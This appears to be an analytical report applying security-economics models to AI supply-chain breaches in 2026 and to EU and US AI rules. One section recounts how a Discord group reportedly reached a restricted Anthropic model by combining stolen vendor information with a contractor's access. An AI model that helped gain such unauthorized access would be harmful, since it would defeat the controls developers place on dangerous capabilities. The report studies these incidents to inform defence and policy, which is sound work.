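Under total effort, another unit of effort is worth vᵢ·e^(−F) to party i, so that party wants the two efforts to add up to ln(vᵢ/cᵢ). That is 4.6 for the developer and 3.0 for the supplier. If the supplier did 3.0 units, the developer would add 1.6. The total would then be more than the supplier wants, so the supplier would cut back and the developer would fill the gap, until the supplier did nothing. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore makes all the effort. The system fails 1 per cent of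 the time, close to the 0.8 per cent that would be best for the two together.

Under weakest link, neither party gains by doing more than the other. The supplier will match the developer only up to 3.0 units, so the party with the lowest ratio determines the maximum effort. The parties can also stay at lower levels. If both do 1 unit, for example, the system fails 37 per cent of the time, but neither can improve it alone. Varian expects them to settle on the highest of these levels because both prefer it.

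| Rule | Who decides | Developer's effort | Supplier's effort | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Each alone | 4.6 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Total effort | Both jointly | 4.8 in all, from either | | 0.8% |
| Weakest link | Each alone, at best | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0% |
| Weakest link | Both jointly | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Under weakest link, finding the joint optimum is the same problem the single owner faces. The stake is $120,000 and each matched pair of units costs $2,000, so the optimum is ln 60, or about 4.1 pairs.

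The shortfall under weakest link comes entirely from the unequal stakes. If the same $120,000 were split evenly, each party would want ln 60 units out of self-interest. In this model, adding a partner therefore does harm only if that partner has little to lose. A volunteer who maintains a free component and would lose only $5,000 from a failure stops at 1.6 units, which leaves everyone with a 20 per cent chance of failure.

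The developer could pay the supplier to do more. Moving from 3.0 to 4.1 units saves the developer about $2,200, after its own extra spending, and costs the supplier about $430. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off, provided the developer can check that the supplier does the work.

Under total effort, a developer that can commit first may prefer to do nothing. The supplier will then buy 3.0 units for itself, leaving the developer with an expected loss of $5,000. If the developer did the work, its spending and expected losses would total $5,600, but the chance of failure would be 1 per cent instead of 5. A developer that releases a model with thin filters and leaves its customers to add their own may be making this calculation. To get the most security, Varian advises having the party with the lower ratio move first. Under weakest link, moving in turn does no harm, because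 whoever goes first can choose 3.0 units knowing that the other will match it, which rules out the worse outcomes.

### From Trivy to Mythos Preview

In March 2026 a chain of supplier breaches began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The malware collected more credentials from the computers that ran it, and the attackers used these to move from one software project to the next.

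Five days later the attackers reached LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. The releases searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM believes the attack came through Trivy, which it had been running as part of its own security checks.

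Mercor, a company whose experts help train AI models, used LiteLLM. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that the company described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. In June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirmed that the malware had let an intruder into its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder had downloaded personal data.

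The last link, from the Mercor breach to unauthorized use of an Anthropic model, is much less certain. In April Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

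| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers publish a malicious Trivy | Documented by Datadog's investigators |
| Trivy to LiteLLM | LiteLLM believes it; Datadog's analysis supports it |
| LiteLLM to Mercor | Confirmed by Mercor |
| Mercor to Mythos Preview | Press reports only; Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment |

Even if the last link is real, the information from Mercor was probably not enough by itself, since the group also used a contractor's access. Better security at Mercor might have stopped them, as might tighter limits on what contractors could reach. A model that resisted every jailbreak would not have prevented the thefts or the access. But the group reportedly used a running service rather than copying the model's weights, so any filters and monitoring on that service could still have limited what they did with it. According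 to Bloomberg, they did not use the model for cyberattacks.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen once so many people had access. For example, if each of 40 companies has an independent 2 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 55 per cent.

LiteLLM's users could avoid the March attack with little effort by "pinning" the library, which means setting their software to install one particular version instead of the newest. Those who had done this did not receive the malicious releases. But a pinned component also misses security fixes until someone updates it.

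LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated environments and stricter checks. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got through again in October, and another release carried malware that stole credentials. LiteLLM had evidently increased its effort, but its customers could not easily have known whether the increase was enough.

### The Fireworks breaches

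Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. It discovered the first on 6 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second began at a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. Across the two breaches, a financially motivated group took billing details, datasets and stored secrets.

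One of the customers was the note-taking service Notion. In its own account, Notion (2026) dates the first warning from Fireworks to 2 November. The data covered by that warning turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on the morning of 3 November and deleted its data there the next day. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that intruders might have reached customers' data as well. The data finally identified as affected included AI chats from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces.

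In most of the affected workspaces, the chats had no label showing who wrote them. This gives only limited protection, because a chat can itself contain a client's name or a password. Notion advised customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its AI, and *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion later found exposed keys to other companies' services.

KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion's help page, which said that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks AI tells customers that it does not store prompts or answers for open models unless they opt in. In its November update, the company repeated that its model-running service keeps no data by default and was unaffected, but it did not discuss Notion. The public statements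 do not resolve this disagreement.

In Varian's terms, Notion paid for effort that it could not observe. A contract lets a customer sue a supplier, but it doesn't show the customer what data the supplier is storing. Decoy credentials like the ones Dragos planted could have revealed the theft, but not that Fireworks was storing the data. Notion's surest protection was to send less data. Notion itself had kept these chats to produce a report for administrators on how their staff used AI.

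The security engineer David reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that two other companies traced incidents to Fireworks. An intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud store that Uber had built for the supplier, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of its coding agents' records. Some of those records contained further credentials, which attackers used to replace the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a tampered copy for about 11 hours. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the attackers also reached several internal systems and customer data. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three cases.

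### When one firm's care is worth less because of another's

Cursor could have protected its own servers perfectly and still lost data through the key it gave Fireworks. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In their main example, an airline can screen every bag it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen its bags.

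In their model, a firm that doesn't invest in security suffers a direct attack with probability p. If its partner doesn't invest, trouble spreads from the partner with probability q, whatever the firm does. The loss L happens at most once. Investing costs c and removes only the direct risk. The firm should therefore invest if

- c is less than pL, when the partner invests;
- c is less than p(1 − q)L, when the partner does not.

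The second threshold is lower because money the firm spends on its own defences is wasted whenever the partner would have let the attacker in anyway.

Suppose a developer and a hosting company each stand to lose $1 million, with p at 10 per cent and q at 20 per cent. Investing in security is worth $100,000 to each company if the other invests and $80,000 if it does not. At a price of $90,000, investing is worthwhile only if the other company also invests, so either both invest or neither does. If neither does, each expects to lose $280,000 a year, over three times what security would have cost. If a company had five partners that did not invest, instead of one, investing would be worth only about $33,000 to it.

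Kunreuther and Heal concluded from the gap between the two thresholds that if somebody persuades or compels one of these firms to invest, the other will invest voluntarily. In larger groups, investment by a few firms can sometimes lead all the rest to invest.

### Only the least protected firm

In the cases so far, one party's carelessness has harmed the others. It can also protect them if the attacker will accept any victim and picks the easiest. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang call this the weakest-target game. In its basic version, the attacker always compromises the least protected firm and leaves the others alone.

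People who steal access to AI models to resell it may go after the easiest targets, since one company's account is about as useful to them as another's. A firm that guards its keys slightly better than others may therefore escape them. Greig cites Google's incident responders, who have seen such thieves run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

Suppose an attacker will target the less protected of two firms, an attack would cost either firm $100,000, and unbeatable protection would cost more than that. Each firm wants to spend slightly more than the other, but once spending gets close to $100,000, it is cheaper to spend nothing and accept the loss. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, so each firm does best to choose its budget unpredictably. On average each spends $50,000, and one of them still loses $100,000. The total is $200,000, about twice what it would be if one firm spent nothing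 and the other spent a token amount.

Grossklags and colleagues find that firms in the weakest-target game almost always spend more than is best for the group, whereas in the weakest-link problem they spend too little. The result depends largely on whether protection stops attacks or only diverts them. In a second version of the game, a firm with full protection is safe even if it has the lowest protection in the group. If full protection cost each of the two firms $30,000, both would buy it and neither would suffer an attack.

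The model also gives firms a second thing to buy. "Self-insurance" reduces the loss from an attack, as a backup copy does, instead of making an attack less likely. A firm's expected payoff is

M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs,

where M is what it starts with, p the chance of an attack and L the loss. Its own protection is e, at a unit price b, and its self-insurance is s, at a unit price c. H is the protection that results from everyone's choices. Unlike H, s depends on nobody else. If H is 0.9, full self-insurance avoids a tenth of the loss pL, and if careless suppliers bring H down to 0.5, it avoids half. A company that can't improve its suppliers' security should therefore put more into reducing what they could lose, by sending them less data and giving them keys that open less.

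### Making the right party pay

Courts and legislators can change these outcomes by changing who bears the loss. Varian's results suggest different rules for total effort and weakest link.

Under total effort, the law should charge the party that can prevent failure most cheaply for everyone else's losses. If the supplier's cost falls to $250 a unit, the developer still does all the work, even though each unit costs it four times as much, because its ratio of benefit to cost is 100 and the supplier's is 80. If the supplier had to pay $100,000 whenever the system failed, it would do 6.2 units of work itself. The two parties' combined spending and expected losses would fall from about $5,800 to $1,800.

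The supplier can pay this money to the developer as compensation. A fully compensated developer has no reason to make any effort, but it shouldn't make any when safety depends on total effort and the supplier's effort costs less. Varian warns that this result is delicate because generous compensation can attract many claimants, some of whom may even try to get injured.

Under weakest link, the same rule would bring down the system. If the supplier had to cover the developer's whole loss, the developer would stop working on security, and no amount of care by the supplier could make up for that. Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care at the joint optimum, here 4.1 units for each party. A party is liable for the other's losses if it falls short of this standard, but not otherwise.

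Once the developer meets the standard, the supplier will too. Meeting it costs the supplier about $4,400 in effort and expected losses, while falling back to its preferred 3.0 units would cost about $9,000, because it would be liable for the developer's losses as well as its own. The published standard also gives both parties a level to aim for, which helps them avoid the worse outcomes where both do little.

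The rule can work even if the supplier can pay only a small part of the loss. In this example, a supplier that could pay only $11,000 of the developer's $100,000 loss would still find it slightly cheaper to comply. A volunteer with no assets could ignore a judgment, and so would have no financial reason to comply. The court must also set the standard at the right level. A standard of 3.0 units would change nothing, because the supplier would do that much anyway.

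### What the EU and US states require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign the chapter must put protections in both the model and the system around it. They must choose a security goal that states which attackers their defences should withstand, and protect unreleased weights against intruders and insiders. They must also adopt safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and similar pressure, such as filtered training data, refusal training and monitoring of inputs and outputs.

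The code exempts a model from the security commitment if someone can already download a more capable one. This fits the theft formula from earlier, since a thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Developers of the largest models must, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

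| Rule | Who must comply | Security | Model-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Stated goal, protection of weights, defence against insiders | Safeguards robust enough to keep systemic risk acceptable |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models, for the framework | Publish and follow own practices for weights | Publish and follow own approach to catastrophic risk |
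| California and Massachusetts data-security rules | Most businesses holding residents' personal data | "Reasonable" or specified protection of that data | None |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None | Protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm |

Unlike Varian's negligence rule, SB 53 lets developers set their own standard. It holds a developer to its published practices, so a company that commits to 3.0 units has to deliver only 3.0. Publication lets customers, investors and staff compare companies, and may work like the visible first move that rules out the worst outcomes under weakest link. The EU code comes closer to an outside standard, because regulators can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the developer still proposes its own security goal.

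Older data-protection rules look much closer to Varian's due care. California law requires businesses to keep reasonable security for certain personal data and lets residents sue some companies after their data is stolen. Massachusetts requires firms to choose suppliers capable of protecting personal data and to bind them by contract. Rules like these cover companies that the frontier laws don't. Uber, for example, filed notices with state attorneys general even though the intruder had come in through a supplier's account.

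But these rules protect personal data, not models. The information about Anthropic's practices that hackers reportedly took from Mercor was at most a trade secret. SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the access to Mythos Preview either, because the theft or alteration of weights counts as an incident under that law only when someone is hurt.

Developers can usually prevent models from giving dangerous help to authorised users at the lowest cost, since no hosting company or software library can retrain the model. It therefore makes sense that the EU code and SB 53 place this duty on developers. SB 243 places its duty on whoever offers a companion chatbot. That operator may rent the model, but it can still add filters and change the product, and residents who suffer harm can sue it.

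### Rules aimed only at large firms

The frontier laws bind a few large developers, while Trivy, LiteLLM, Mercor and Fireworks all fall outside their main duties. Under weakest link, regulating only the developers looks futile. If the law requires the developer in the first example to do 4.1 units but leaves the supplier free to choose, the supplier still stops at 3.0. The developer spends another $1,100, and the system still fails 5 per cent of the time.

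This is a good argument against counting a large firm's own controls as protection against every route, but a weaker one against the laws themselves, because a large firm can affect what its suppliers do. If the law held the developer responsible for failures anywhere in the chain, the developer would have more reason to pay the supplier, audit it or replace it. It could also depend less on the supplier by pinning software versions or issuing keys with narrower permissions. Where Kunreuther and Heal's two outcomes are possible, making one firm invest may be enough to get the others to invest too.

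Large firms have less influence over free software. If a flaw in a shared library would cost 1,000 companies $5,000 each, and $100,000 of work would prevent it, the work would save them $5 million in total, but no company would lose enough to justify paying for it alone. Each can also hope that another will pay. A developer with $200,000 at stake would pay for the work alone, so a rule that raised the largest user's stake could protect all of them. If the volunteer who wrote the library were made liable, they would be more likely to abandon it than to fix it.

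Some harms have no weak link among suppliers. If only three companies have a model that can give real help with a biological weapon, rules for those three cover nearly every way to get that help until an open model catches up. An intruder at Mercor or Fireworks does not make the model more likely to answer dangerous questions.

Extending the same duties to every small supplier could be expensive. If compliance cost each firm $50,000 a year, covering 10,000 suppliers would cost $500 million a year, and firms whose failure would harm nobody else would pay much of it. If thieves just look for the easiest victim, a minimum standard might also raise everyone's spending without reducing the number of attacks, unless it were high enough to defeat them. A supplier's duties should depend on what it can access rather than on its size. A ten-person company with a key to a developer's customer records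 should meet a demanding standard, but a much larger company that supplies the office furniture need not.
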